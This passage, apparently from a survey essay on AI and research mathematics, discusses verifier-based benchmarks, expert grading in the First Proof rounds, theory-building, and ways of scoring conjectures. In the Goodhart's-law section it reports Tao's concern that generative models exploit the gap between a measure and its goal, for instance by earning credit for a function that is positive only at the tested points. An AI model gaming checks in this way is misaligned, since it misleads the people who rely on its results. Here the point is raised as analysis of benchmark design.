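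Ease of checking also doesn't explain some large differences in AI performance. GPT-6 Astra did far better on FrontierMath's Tier 4 than on the Erdős problems, although programs check the answers to both. The prediction is also hard to refute because it covers only solvable tasks. If AI never finds three mutually orthogonal Latin squares of order 10, that may be because no such squares exist.

That problem has Wei's first four properties but no useful way to rank failed attempts. Wei suggests that averaging pass/fail results over many examples can replace such a ranking. This works for a set of 1,000 exercises, but not for a single unsolved problem on which every attempt scores zero. The rule is therefore a better guide to which kinds of task AI companies can train on than to when a particular problem will be solved. If the rule is broadly right, designers can make AI progress on a question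 more likely by turning it into a checkable task.

### When a measure becomes a target

Tao, who helps run both the list of constants and the SAIR competition, warns that this influence can backfire. His concern is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the past, mathematicians solving a hard problem usually also developed techniques, trained students and came to understand the subject better, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable sign of overall progress. If companies optimise for that number alone, it may rise without these other benefits.

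Tao says AI makes this more likely because generative models are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure, and because AI companies have a financial incentive to produce results they can advertise. As an early sign, he notes that the website for Erdős problems already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check.

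Better verifiers address only part of this concern. They can stop a model from earning credit for a function that is positive only at the tested points, but they can't ensure that anyone learns from a correct solution. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise stresses that checking a formal proof does not establish that it contributes anything new to mathematics.

Wei replies to one version of the objection. In ordinary machine learning, a model that performs well only on the problems it trained on is a failure, because it is meant to handle new ones. With an important unsolved problem, the purpose is to solve that problem. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 would be just as valid and useful to mathematicians if a company had tuned its entire system to find it.

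This argument is convincing when the problem is worth solving, so it makes the choice of problems more important. But if a company trains a model on a verifier for months and the model then solves the problem, the result is new mathematics but weak evidence of how the model would do on problems it has not practised. A designer who wants both new mathematics and a good measurement could publish some problems with free verifiers for anyone to train on, and keep others private until the test.

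## Theory-building and other work that a checker cannot score

Every challenge described so far starts from a question somebody has already posed. Mathematicians also build theories by creating definitions, frameworks and general methods. In a 2000 essay, the mathematician Timothy Gowers described two cultures, one of mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and one of those who mainly want to build and understand theories. Most mathematicians do some of both.

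Tao considers theory-building at least as significant as problem-solving. He quotes a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who argued that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to meet and should judge their work by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". By that standard, a proof that nobody can follow achieves little, even if a computer has confirmed every step. Mathematicians can also achieve a lot by finding a good definition, without proving anything.

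### How entropy became useful

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) gives an example of a definition whose worth became clear only through later use. In the 1950s mathematicians were studying Bernoulli shifts, which model an endless series of independent rolls of the same die, fair or loaded. Two shifts are isomorphic if some rule translates the rolls of one die into rolls of the other and back, preserves probabilities, and works the same way at every point in the series. For most pairs, nobody could tell whether such a rule existed.

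Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted the idea of entropy from physics to such systems in 1958 and 1959. If the faces of a die have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), the average number of bits of information in a roll. A fair coin has entropy 1, and a fair three-sided die has entropy log₂ 3, or about 1.585. Isomorphic shifts must have equal entropy, so no translation rule exists between the coin's shift and the die's.

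In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved the converse, that any two Bernoulli shifts with equal entropy are isomorphic. For example, a fair four-sided die has entropy 2. So does a five-sided die that lands on one face half the time and on each of the others an eighth of the time, since 1/2 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 × 3 = 2. A translation rule therefore exists between the two shifts, even though they look quite different. In 2010 Lewis Bowen extended the definition of entropy to a much wider class of systems and used it to answer questions that could not be answered with the original.

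A judge in 1959 could have seen that entropy distinguished the coin from the three-sided die. But nobody knew yet that entropy alone determines whether any two Bernoulli shifts are isomorphic. Ornstein proved this eleven years later.

### Why a verifier can't score a theory

The designer of a verifier has to fix a format and a list of conditions before the solver starts, but in theory-building, much of the work is deciding what kind of object to look for. In 1936, for instance, Alan Turing modeled a human clerk following a rulebook as a mathematical object, the Turing machine. Gangloff points out that Turing did not choose the best option from an existing list of ways to formalize computation. A designer who specified the format of a Turing machine in advance would have done the most important part for the solver. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, unlike Turing, search for objects of a kind that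 the problem statement has already named.

If the designer instead accepts any definition that Lean can process, this guarantees only that the definition makes sense. For example, we could call a whole number "balanced" if it has as many prime factors, counting repeats, as decimal digits. Then 15 = 3 × 5 is balanced, and the balanced one-digit numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Lean would accept this definition and any correct proofs about it, but the resulting framework would be useless because mathematicians have no reason to care about balanced numbers.

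Gangloff considers scoring a definition by its fruitfulness, which depends on how much rich, unifying structure follows from it. This is better than counting the theorems that follow, because a program can generate theorems endlessly for balanced numbers too. A search system could propose definitions and keep the most fruitful ones, but the score can only rank the kinds of definitions that the system already proposes. (Measures of how interesting a conjecture is have related problems.) The score may also take years to become reliable, whereas training requires a score for each attempt within minutes.

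A designer could try to avoid the wait by training a model only on mathematics from before 1958 and testing whether it comes up with entropy. But this would compare the model's work with a stored answer, so an equally good theory that nobody happened to develop would fail.

The same difficulty arises when experts do the grading. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) tested AI systems on ten questions from current research. In one, from the mathematician Sucharit Sarkar, the systems had to decide whether a new kind of space, built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word, can always be shrunk continuously to a point. Sarkar wrote beforehand that the novelty lay in the definition. Once his team had it, they proved one property of the space in about an hour. They tried for another two or three hours to prove a stronger property, failed, and then quickly found a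 counterexample. The test could grade only the answer to the question, which was easier to find than the definition.

Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good definitions and conjectures at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

### What the designers say they leave out

A collection of problems with verifiers is also a biased sample of problem-solving, because problems that suit a verifier are not typical of mathematics. All three editorial board members of FrontierMath: Open Problems acknowledge this in their commentary for Epoch AI, but they emphasise different consequences.

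Thomas Bloom is concerned about how people would interpret a high score. If AI systems solved every problem in the collection, he would conclude that they had reached the frontier of research for a certain type of question. They might still be worse than people at other kinds of research, since concrete constructions may be especially suitable for AI. Daniel Litt is more concerned with coverage, and expects the collection to "miss vast swathes of mathematical activity".

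Dan Romik explains that the format is biased towards finding a counterexample over showing that every object has some property. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, are complex numbers with real part exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.

Romik noted that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. To disprove the hypothesis, a solver could submit a small rectangle in the complex plane that lies strictly between real parts 1/2 and 1. The verifier would use interval arithmetic to follow the zeta function's value around the rectangle's edge and count how many times it circles zero. This count equals the number of zeros inside the rectangle, so a count of one or more would disprove the hypothesis. A proof would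 have to rule out zeros in infinitely many such rectangles, which checking a finite list cannot do.

Romik also expected that, for at least the next year, AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and consist mostly of counterexamples or rare objects.

### Is AI good only at constructions?

If Romik's forecast were right, a collection of construction problems would make AI look better at mathematics than it is. The evidence in August 2026 was consistent with this. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, were solved by finding examples or counterexamples. He added that AI could also prove difficult general statements, though mostly less famous ones.

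OpenAI's release on 6 October provided much more evidence. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of those problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

This shows that the model can do much more than find counterexamples, but not that it is equally good at other kinds of solution. If 400 of the 4,000 problems could be settled by a counterexample, for instance, the model would have solved almost 20% of those and only about 8% of the rest. Nobody can calculate the real rates while most of the problems are still open.

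A comparison with human mathematicians partly avoids this difficulty. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them, and found that 95 of the top 300 had been resolved since May 2026. Explicit counterexamples make up about one in five of the AI results on these problems, compared with one in four of the results that people obtained over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds account for a third of the results in both groups. These figures show no sign that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do.

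Such counts depend on what is classed as a counterexample, so two people classifying the 372 results might get somewhat different totals. Gowers discusses Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The theorem asserts that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is such a sum, so one could say that Vinogradov found an example of N. Mathematicians still call the result a theorem, because the hard part was proving the claim for every odd number larger than N.

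The Riemann hypothesis then became the clearest exception to Romik's forecast. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is roughly 17 million lines of code and came without an explanatory paper. The next day, the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

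This breakthrough was neither a counterexample nor short. The preference for constructions now seems to come more from the tests than from the models. A benchmark that accepted only counterexamples would have missed the Riemann hypothesis and almost four-fifths of OpenAI's October results. Lean can check whether proofs of general statements are correct, but not whether they contain a valuable new theory.

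### Construction problems that need new ideas

One reply to the charge of sampling bias is that a well-chosen construction problem can force someone to develop new theory. Gowers gives an example involving the Banach–Mazur distance between two n-dimensional spaces, each with its own way of measuring length. This distance is the smallest factor by which one must distort lengths to turn one space into the other. A classical theorem implies that it is never more than n, but some of the most familiar spaces are only about √n apart. For n = 10,000, that is a distance of about 100, compared with an upper bound of 10,000.

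In 1981 Gluskin showed that distances proportional to n occur. He chose both spaces at random, in a carefully designed way, and proved that they are very likely to be far apart. Answering the question required only pairs of distant spaces, but Gowers describes Gluskin's idea as highly influential.

Other theories are unlikely to have come from such a challenge. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of degree five. Some of these equations can still be solved that way, but nobody could explain which ones. Évariste Galois answered this by associating a group of permutations with each equation, an idea that led to group theory. Mathematicians could have met a challenge to find solvable equations of degree five with x⁵ = 2, x⁵ = 3 and so on, without getting any closer to Galois's explanation.

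Epoch AI hopes its collection will help detect when AI starts to develop new theory, but says that only analysis of the solutions can show which problems needed it. The cases solved so far show why this is hard to judge. The hypergraph solution improved a known construction, the M23 polynomial came from a calculation whose success nobody can yet explain, and the first announcement of the Hadamard matrix did not describe the method.

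A verifier would return the same "pass" for an object found through an idea like Gluskin's and for one found by a very large search. A designer can make new theory more likely by choosing problems on which search has failed badly, and can ask the solver to explain the method when submitting the object. Specialists would still have to read that explanation to judge whether it contains anything new.

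### New theory or recombined methods

Until the summer of 2026, most experts who commented on AI's results saw them as new combinations of known methods. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive results had applied known techniques. Bloom says that mathematics is full of gaps between specialities and that AI has proved very good at filling them, and asks whether AI can also extend the outer boundary of the subject.

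Gowers reports that experts were often amazed by a solution at first, then realised that someone with the right expertise and a small hint could have found it quite easily. He suggests that models succeed partly by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. People can't try as many, so they rely more on judging which ideas are promising. If a proof takes 12 steps and each step offers ten plausible options, there are a trillion paths to explore. Someone who can narrow each step to two options has only 4,096. In August, Gowers thought people might still have an advantage on problems where this judgement matters most, though he expected models to improve quickly.

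In the *First Proof Second Batch* tests, Abouzaid and colleagues similarly found that AI systems tended to do best when a problem resembled results already in the literature. But one system impressed the referees by using a new approach, different from the human solution, to answer a question about a heat equation with random noise.

OpenAI's 7/8 theorem supports both readings. Leech and colleagues note that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and quote one commenter who saw "nothing much" original in it. But the paper also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting numbers such as primes), and at least one follow-up paper has already appeared.

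Gangloff goes further and argues that current models can only recombine existing building blocks, so some kinds of mathematical invention are out of their reach in principle. But Gangloff infers this from the results so far and admits that it is not an established fact about how the models work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the matter, because the question dates from 1859 and the proof adapts an older argument for a related problem.

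However, new theory can use old ingredients. Kolmogorov and Sinai borrowed entropy from physics, and their definition changed the study of dynamical systems. A better test of new theory is what the method makes possible afterwards. Gowers says he would be convinced by an AI proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem, which far surpassed all earlier bounds, used a method he had never thought of trying, and led to much further work. Even then, he warns, an idea that looks original might come from an obscure paper in the training data.

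By this criterion, the evidence up to August favours recombination, and it is too early to judge the results from the autumn. Within a day of the announcement, computer checks established that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but understanding the proof is taking longer. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

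### Expert grading in First Proof

The main alternative to a verifier is to have experts read the solutions. The First Proof project began doing this informally in February 2026. Its first report, *First Proof* (2026), limits the project's aim to the final and most clearly specified stage of research, when mathematicians already understand the question and the framework. Checking was harder than expected. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt says the models solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

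The second round, in May and June 2026, used a formal procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in at most eight pages but had not published. The organisers had first tried candidate problems on several public models, none of which solved any of the ten.
2. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One system failed to produce a solution to one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 submissions.
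3. Thirty referees graded the submissions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each one.
4. The editors rated each submission as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor only if a referee was confident enough in a specialist's ability to fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

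A passing grade meant one of the top two ratings. Jiang and colleagues caution that the seven problems with a passing grade are the total across all four systems, not one system's score.

Running the systems cost about $9,100 in total, from $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to almost $4,800 for a program that called the same model many times. The referees met for two days, so grading took up to 60 person-days of expert work, or about a day and a half per submission. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem, so the expert time spent grading its submissions was probably worth much more than the computing.

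Experts can grade answers to questions that have no fixed target. One problem involves independent events that each happen with probability p and have non-negative weights adding up to 1. It asks for which p the total weight of the events that happen is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors could prove this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking the question to a famous conjecture. A system called ProofCouncil missed that link but proved the claim for other values, including p = 2/k for every whole number k from 6 upwards. The referees judged this partial answer correct and new, though it would have failed a comparison with the contributors' answer.

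Referees also notice faults that do not affect correctness. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them did not cite his paper, although one of those two copied its terminology and labels. Lean would accept a correct formal version of such a proof, but a journal would probably reject the manuscript.

First Proof (2026) reported the results of a third round on 14 October:

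| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Problems that at least one system solved | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 solved for about $3,200 | 9 solved for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 solved for $117 | 7 solved for $36 |

The problems and the scoring changed between rounds, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees now score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Only four of the ten solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores, which mostly reflected weak exposition. Expert graders can therefore still distinguish good from poor mathematical writing when nearly all the answers are correct.

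Reusing the referees' work could reduce the cost. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the second round's submissions into a test in which automatic graders must find the errors that referees reported. The test leaves out one error-prone system and every solution on which the referees disagreed, which makes the answer key more reliable but removes the cases where judgement matters most. Doing well on this test would show that a grader can find mistakes, but not that it can recognise a valuable idea.

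### Indirect signs of a useful theory

Nobody can score a theory when it first appears, but a designer might look for measurable signs that it has become useful, such as how often later work reuses its definitions or methods. Entropy, for example, would eventually have done well on this measure. Formal libraries like Mathlib make the counting fairly easy, because a program can list every theorem that depends on a given definition.

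The count is easy to inflate, however, especially for a model that writes hundreds of papers at once. Four other manuscripts in OpenAI's October release cite its 7/8 theorem, and its solution to another famous problem depends on two other new results from the same release. These citations may be legitimate, but they do not show that anyone else has found the work useful. A fairer measure would count only reuse by independent authors. Even this favours old and basic definitions, such as that of a prime number, so the comparison should be between definitions of similar age in the same field.

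Another sign is that later proofs of the same result become shorter or need less background. The Komlós conjecture is a recent example. The conjecture is that, for any vectors of length at most 1, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that no coordinate of the signed sum exceeds a fixed constant in absolute value, however many vectors and coordinates there are.

*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes the work that followed the first proof, by Guo, Fang and Lu, which was quite technical and gave a constant of about 7.5. Akbas and Sra lowered this to about 6.9 with a further AI-assisted proof. Others found that most of the heavy machinery was unnecessary if one did not need the best constant, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof. A record problem based on the constant would have rewarded only the improvement from 7.5 to 6.9, although the simpler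 proofs probably did more to help mathematicians understand the result.

Length is a crude measure of simplicity, particularly in Lean. The 1.2-million-line disproof of the unit distance conjecture would become far shorter if Mathlib gained one missing theorem, but its main idea would be no clearer. Tao also warns that a highly polished proof can be harder to learn from. Authors often leave traces of their own difficulties, such as a lemma proved with unusual care, that show readers where to slow down, and a model rewarded for brevity might remove them.

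Tao considers the slowest stage of mathematical work the most valuable. This is when mathematicians replace the first proof of a result with the right one, state the result in its natural generality, and make it part of what they teach. The people running a benchmark could track some of this process by asking specialists to review each solved problem again after one, five and ten years. The specialists could record who had reused the method and whether a simpler proof had appeared. The results would come too late to compare or train current models, but they could show which of today's challenges had led to useful theory.

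## Whether conjecture-making can be scored

Conjecture-making means proposing new mathematical statements that are worth trying to prove. It looks easier to score than theory-building because a program can read and test a single statement, but it is hard to decide whether that statement is worth proving. AI systems can now generate conjectures faster than mathematicians can read them, so a reliable score would help researchers test models and decide which conjectures to pursue.

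### What a machine can test

A good conjecture is usually precise, probably true, new, not trivial and worth proving. Programs can check the first four qualities to some extent:

| Quality | Available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Lean accepts the statement | Whether it means what its author intended |
| Probably true | A program finds no counterexample | Counterexamples outside the range it searched |
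| New | A literature search finds no earlier version | The same idea in different notation |
| Not trivial | Automated provers fail to prove it quickly | Whether the difficulty is of any interest |
| Worth proving | None | |

These checks remove a lot of weak material. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models proposed 792 conjectures in group theory. Only about 420 were distinct, and computer tests found counterexamples to all but 40 of those. Another system, LeanConjecturer, generated more than 12,000 statements, of which about 3,700 were valid and too hard for simple automatic proof methods.

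A conjecture can pass every check and still be unimportant, and many in *OEIS Open* may be. A closed form that matches a number to 20 digits is a well-supported conjecture, but someone other than the solver chose the number.

Filters can also discard valuable ideas. In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884 = 196,883 + 1, which any prover would classify as trivial. But 196,883 is the dimension of the smallest space on which the Monster, the largest sporadic group, acts as a group of symmetries, and 196,884 comes from the theory of modular forms, which seemed unrelated to the Monster. *Mathematical conjecture generation using machine intelligence* (2023) cites McKay's observation as the start of "monstrous moonshine", the theory that connects the two subjects.

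A false conjecture can still be useful. Euler was wrong about orthogonal Latin squares, yet mathematicians are still getting new results from the question he raised. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore look for conjectures that would be valuable whether proved or refuted.

### Three statements that simple scores rank wrongly

Consider three statements about positive whole numbers:

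1. For every n, the number n¹³ − n is a multiple of 2730.
2. For every n, the numbers n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 have no common factor greater than 1.
3. For every exponent n greater than 2, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution.

The first statement is true but dull. A theorem from any first course in number theory shows that n¹³ − n is a multiple of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 13, whose product is 2730. A program could produce endless similar statements by changing the exponent.

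The second statement is false, but its smallest counterexample has 52 digits. A computer testing a billion values per second would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach it.

The third is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down in about 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved in 1994. According to *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023), it led to a new field, algebraic number theory.

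Suppose a program had to rank these statements before anyone had proved or disproved them. If it counted the tests each one passed, all three would get full marks. If it rewarded statements that an automated prover could prove, the dull one would rank first. If it rewarded statements that passed the tests but could not be proved quickly, the false one would tie with Fermat's.

A better prover could break the tie by using algebra to find the 52-digit counterexample instead of trying every value. But Fermat's statement would then rank first only because the program had eliminated the other two. The scores still wouldn't reflect that trying to prove it would lead to a new field.

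### From hand-written formulas to learned scores

Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, proposed relations between numerical properties of graphs. It kept a conjecture only if its earlier conjectures did not already imply it. HR, a program from around 2000, built new concepts out of old ones and ranked them by formulas. One formula, applicability, is the share of known cases that fit a concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, "prime" fits four and scores 0.4, while "greater than zero" fits all ten and scores 1. Another, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept, so simple concepts score higher whether or not they lead to further results.

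In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a score instead of writing one by hand. Their environment, FERMAT, starts from a few basic ideas, such as zero, addition and equality, and applies fixed rules to create definitions and conjectures. An automatic prover then tries to settle the conjectures. For example, one rule turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. Counting a number's divisors and requiring exactly two then gives the primes.

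The rules can create too many definitions to explore, so FERMAT needs a score to decide which ones to develop. A method called EvoAbstract has a language model write short Python programs that compute this score. It improves these programs the same way FunSearch does, but also saves useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse.

A scoring program does well if it leads FERMAT to many items on a fixed list. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. For a finite field with 27 elements, it contains 67. The table gives the average number of listed items that each method found in a one-minute run from three starting points:

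| Method | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility, the best HR formula | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| FunSearch | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The learned scores beat the hand-written ones, most clearly when starting from basic arithmetic. It is less clear that saving code helped. EvoAbstract did better than FunSearch from only one starting point, and its results there varied so much across the four runs that the difference could easily be due to chance.

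The best average coverage of the number theory list is only 13%. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that FERMAT discovered primality but found few of the listed conjectures. The learned scores for equality were also too high, which led to many redundant statements.

Like any comparison with stored answers, this test gives no credit for a valuable concept that the textbook omits.

### Ratings by people and models

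Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with college-level mathematics and 12 language models to rate how interesting competition problems were. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the people were split randomly in half, one half's ratings accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would. However, there were only 18 problems, and a few obvious cases, such as "What is 28 + 13?", could produce much of the agreement.

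The models also seem to have reached their ratings differently from people. Reasoning models' difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for individual people, so these models may have been rating little more than difficulty. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad disagreed about what makes a problem interesting, whereas most models gave nearly the same answers every time.

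Agreement was much weaker on problems that models had written. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and could be due to chance. A model that judges human-written problems well may therefore score machine-made conjectures badly.

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) compares two AI agents that each proposed a conjecture based on each of 30 research papers. The first agent began by recording how theorems in related papers build on one another. The second had the same budget but no prescribed method. Three models judged the conjectures. Excluding ties, they preferred the first agent's conjecture 63% of the time and considered it more significant 66% of the time, but they found the second agent's more plausible 68% of the time.

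One of the papers, on a game called Wythoff Nim in which players take tokens from two piles, proved that if you change which player wins in finitely many positions, the pattern of losing positions is eventually a shifted version of the original. The first agent proposed a formula for a whole family of games, while the second proposed a refinement for Wythoff Nim. The judges preferred the formula. This broader claim would be more valuable if true, but it could also be false in more ways.

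A rating that combines significance and plausibility has to balance the two. Giving too much weight to significance rewards grand claims that may be false, while giving too much to plausibility rewards small, safe extensions of known results.

A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers also compared the two conjectures for each one, without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the first agent's in eight cases. If each choice were a coin toss, the first agent would win at least eight times about 19% of the time. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preferences, not eventual mathematical value.

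Even the greatest experts can misjudge a conjecture. Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote in 1816 that Fermat's Last Theorem interested him very little, because he could easily come up with many such statements that nobody could prove or refute.

### Predicting what mathematicians single out

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) examines choices that mathematicians had already made instead of asking for their opinions. It tries to predict which of 237,115 Mathlib theorems people had singled out in three ways. Contributors listed 3,205 theorems as main results in the library's documentation. Curated lists, such as one of 100 famous theorems, include 414. Comments in the code refer to 1,684 by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem.

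Gangloff measured features of each theorem's statement and proof, including the statement's length, its similarity to earlier results, the proof's length, the number of layers of earlier theorems beneath it, and the range of fields it draws on. A statistical model then learned how much weight to give each feature. Separately, a language model rated each theorem from 0 to 9 based only on its statement, with the theorem's name removed.

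The study reports accuracy as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out scores higher than a randomly chosen one that they did not. Suppose two singled-out theorems score 9 and 5, and three others score 7, 4 and 2. The 9 is higher than all three of the others and the 5 is higher than two, so the ranking is right for five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

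| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| All features of the statement and proof | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Features and judge together | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The features had an advantage over the judge because they included information about the proof. When given the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, the judge roughly matched the features on main results and named theorems and did better on curated lists. Combining the two worked best, so each must contribute information that the other lacks.

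The weaker result for the ratio of proof length to statement length is important because some conjecture generators rely on that ratio alone. *Compression is all you need* (2026) describes statements that would get misleadingly high ratios. The statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols can be short even when k is enormous, but any proof of it within the system must have a length at least proportional to the square root of k. Increasing k can therefore make the ratio as high as one likes without making the statement more interesting.

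An AUROC of 0.78 is good enough to shorten a long list but not to pick the best items. In a field with 10,000 theorems that nobody had marked as main results, about 2,200 would rank above a main result on average.

### Why these scores may not work for new conjectures

A new conjecture has no proof, so it lacks many of the most useful features. Gangloff's results on 20,144 research papers show how much this could matter. The task was to predict which results appeared in a paper's introduction. Features of the statement alone had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. Features of the proof reached 0.63, and the language-model judge reached 0.67.

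Every theorem in Mathlib is true, and somebody thought it worth adding to the library. A conjecture generator produces many false or pointless statements, and Mathlib contains no examples of these for training a score to recognise them.

Generators also produce many slight variations on the same idea. Gangloff tested whether the original theorem could be picked out from such variations. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of 1,467 theorems, and Gangloff kept only the variants that an automatic prover could prove. The judge picked the original from its group 34% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing. The features did about as well once Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text, but this small advantage over guessing mostly disappeared on kinds of variant that were not in the training data.

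The judge did slightly better on papers posted after its release than on older ones, so its accuracy didn't come only from training data showing which results had become important. A judge is therefore a reasonable first filter for new conjectures, though its accuracy on them is unknown.

### Recovering a hidden theorem

Another approach is to hide a known theorem and see whether a model proposes it. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) did this with 61 main theorems from 12 papers. They gave a model the definitions, objects and assumptions behind each theorem, but not the theorem itself. By varying how much of this background they provided, they obtained 793 conjectures. Another model scored each conjecture from 0 to 1 for quality and for agreement with the hidden theorem.

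With the full background, the average was 0.93 for quality but only 0.61 for agreement. The model usually wrote a sensible statement, but often not the one in the paper. The quality score is unreliable because the judge could see the hidden theorem when rating quality, and a second judge's scores differed substantially from the first's.

The background material can make the theorem easy to guess. One paper defines a "reduced relative Gröbner basis", a standard form used in computer algebra, and proves that there is exactly one for each object of a certain kind. The model conjectured the same thing. Mathematicians who define a standard form usually hope to prove that it exists and is unique, so the definition already contained much of the creative work. In an audit, LaHue and colleagues found possible clues in 58 of the 61 sets of background material, though none stated the theorem outright.

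A high agreement score doesn't show that a conjecture is true, either. A conjecture that left out the single exception to Dai and Lin's bound on book Ramsey numbers would look almost identical to their theorem but be false. A true conjecture that went far beyond the hidden theorem could lose marks for being different. A model that had memorized the paper would score very well.

*COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) compares generated claims with later papers instead. The system reads a paper and proposes a claim that might follow from it. A search program then uses the claim to look for papers that cited the original. In 50.8% of tests, one of these papers appeared in the top ten out of 47,000. This test rewards a system for predicting what mathematicians were about to do anyway, so a conjecture that opened a new direction would score badly. Busbib and Werman note that no proof assistant checked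 the claims.

### Surviving attempts at refutation

Counterexample search needs no hidden answer, but it depends on where the tester looks. Das discusses a conjecture by an AI system called HypothesiX about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. It involves a number B, which depends on a limit x and on a number Q that is a multiple of 6 and a product of different primes:

1. Sort the primes up to x by their remainder on division by Q.
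2. Find all pairs of remainders r and r + 2 that have no factor in common with Q.
3. For each pair, take the smaller of the two counts of primes. The sum of these is B.

HypothesiX conjectured that, for every such Q and every x ≥ 7, there are at most B + 2 twin prime pairs up to x. Das tested this for Q = 30 and Q = 210 with x up to a million and found no counterexample.

However, the conjecture fails for Q = 2310 and x = 13. There are three twin prime pairs up to 13: (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13). Since 2310 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, the only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13. No pair of remainders has a prime in both places, so B is 0 and the conjecture allows only two twin prime pairs. About two million tests did not reveal this counterexample because they covered many values of x but only two of Q. The idea can still be useful, and Das proves a weaker version in which a constant may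 depend on Q.

Scoring conjectures by searching for counterexamples also rewards cautious claims. For example, nobody will refute the statement that there are at most x twin prime pairs up to x, but mathematicians would learn nothing from it.

Long and colleagues make the test harder by having automated provers try both to prove and to refute 100 conjectures that their system constructed. This removes easy truths as well as easy falsehoods. But a conjecture that survives may be hard for uninteresting reasons, and the result depends on the provers, so better ones may settle it later.

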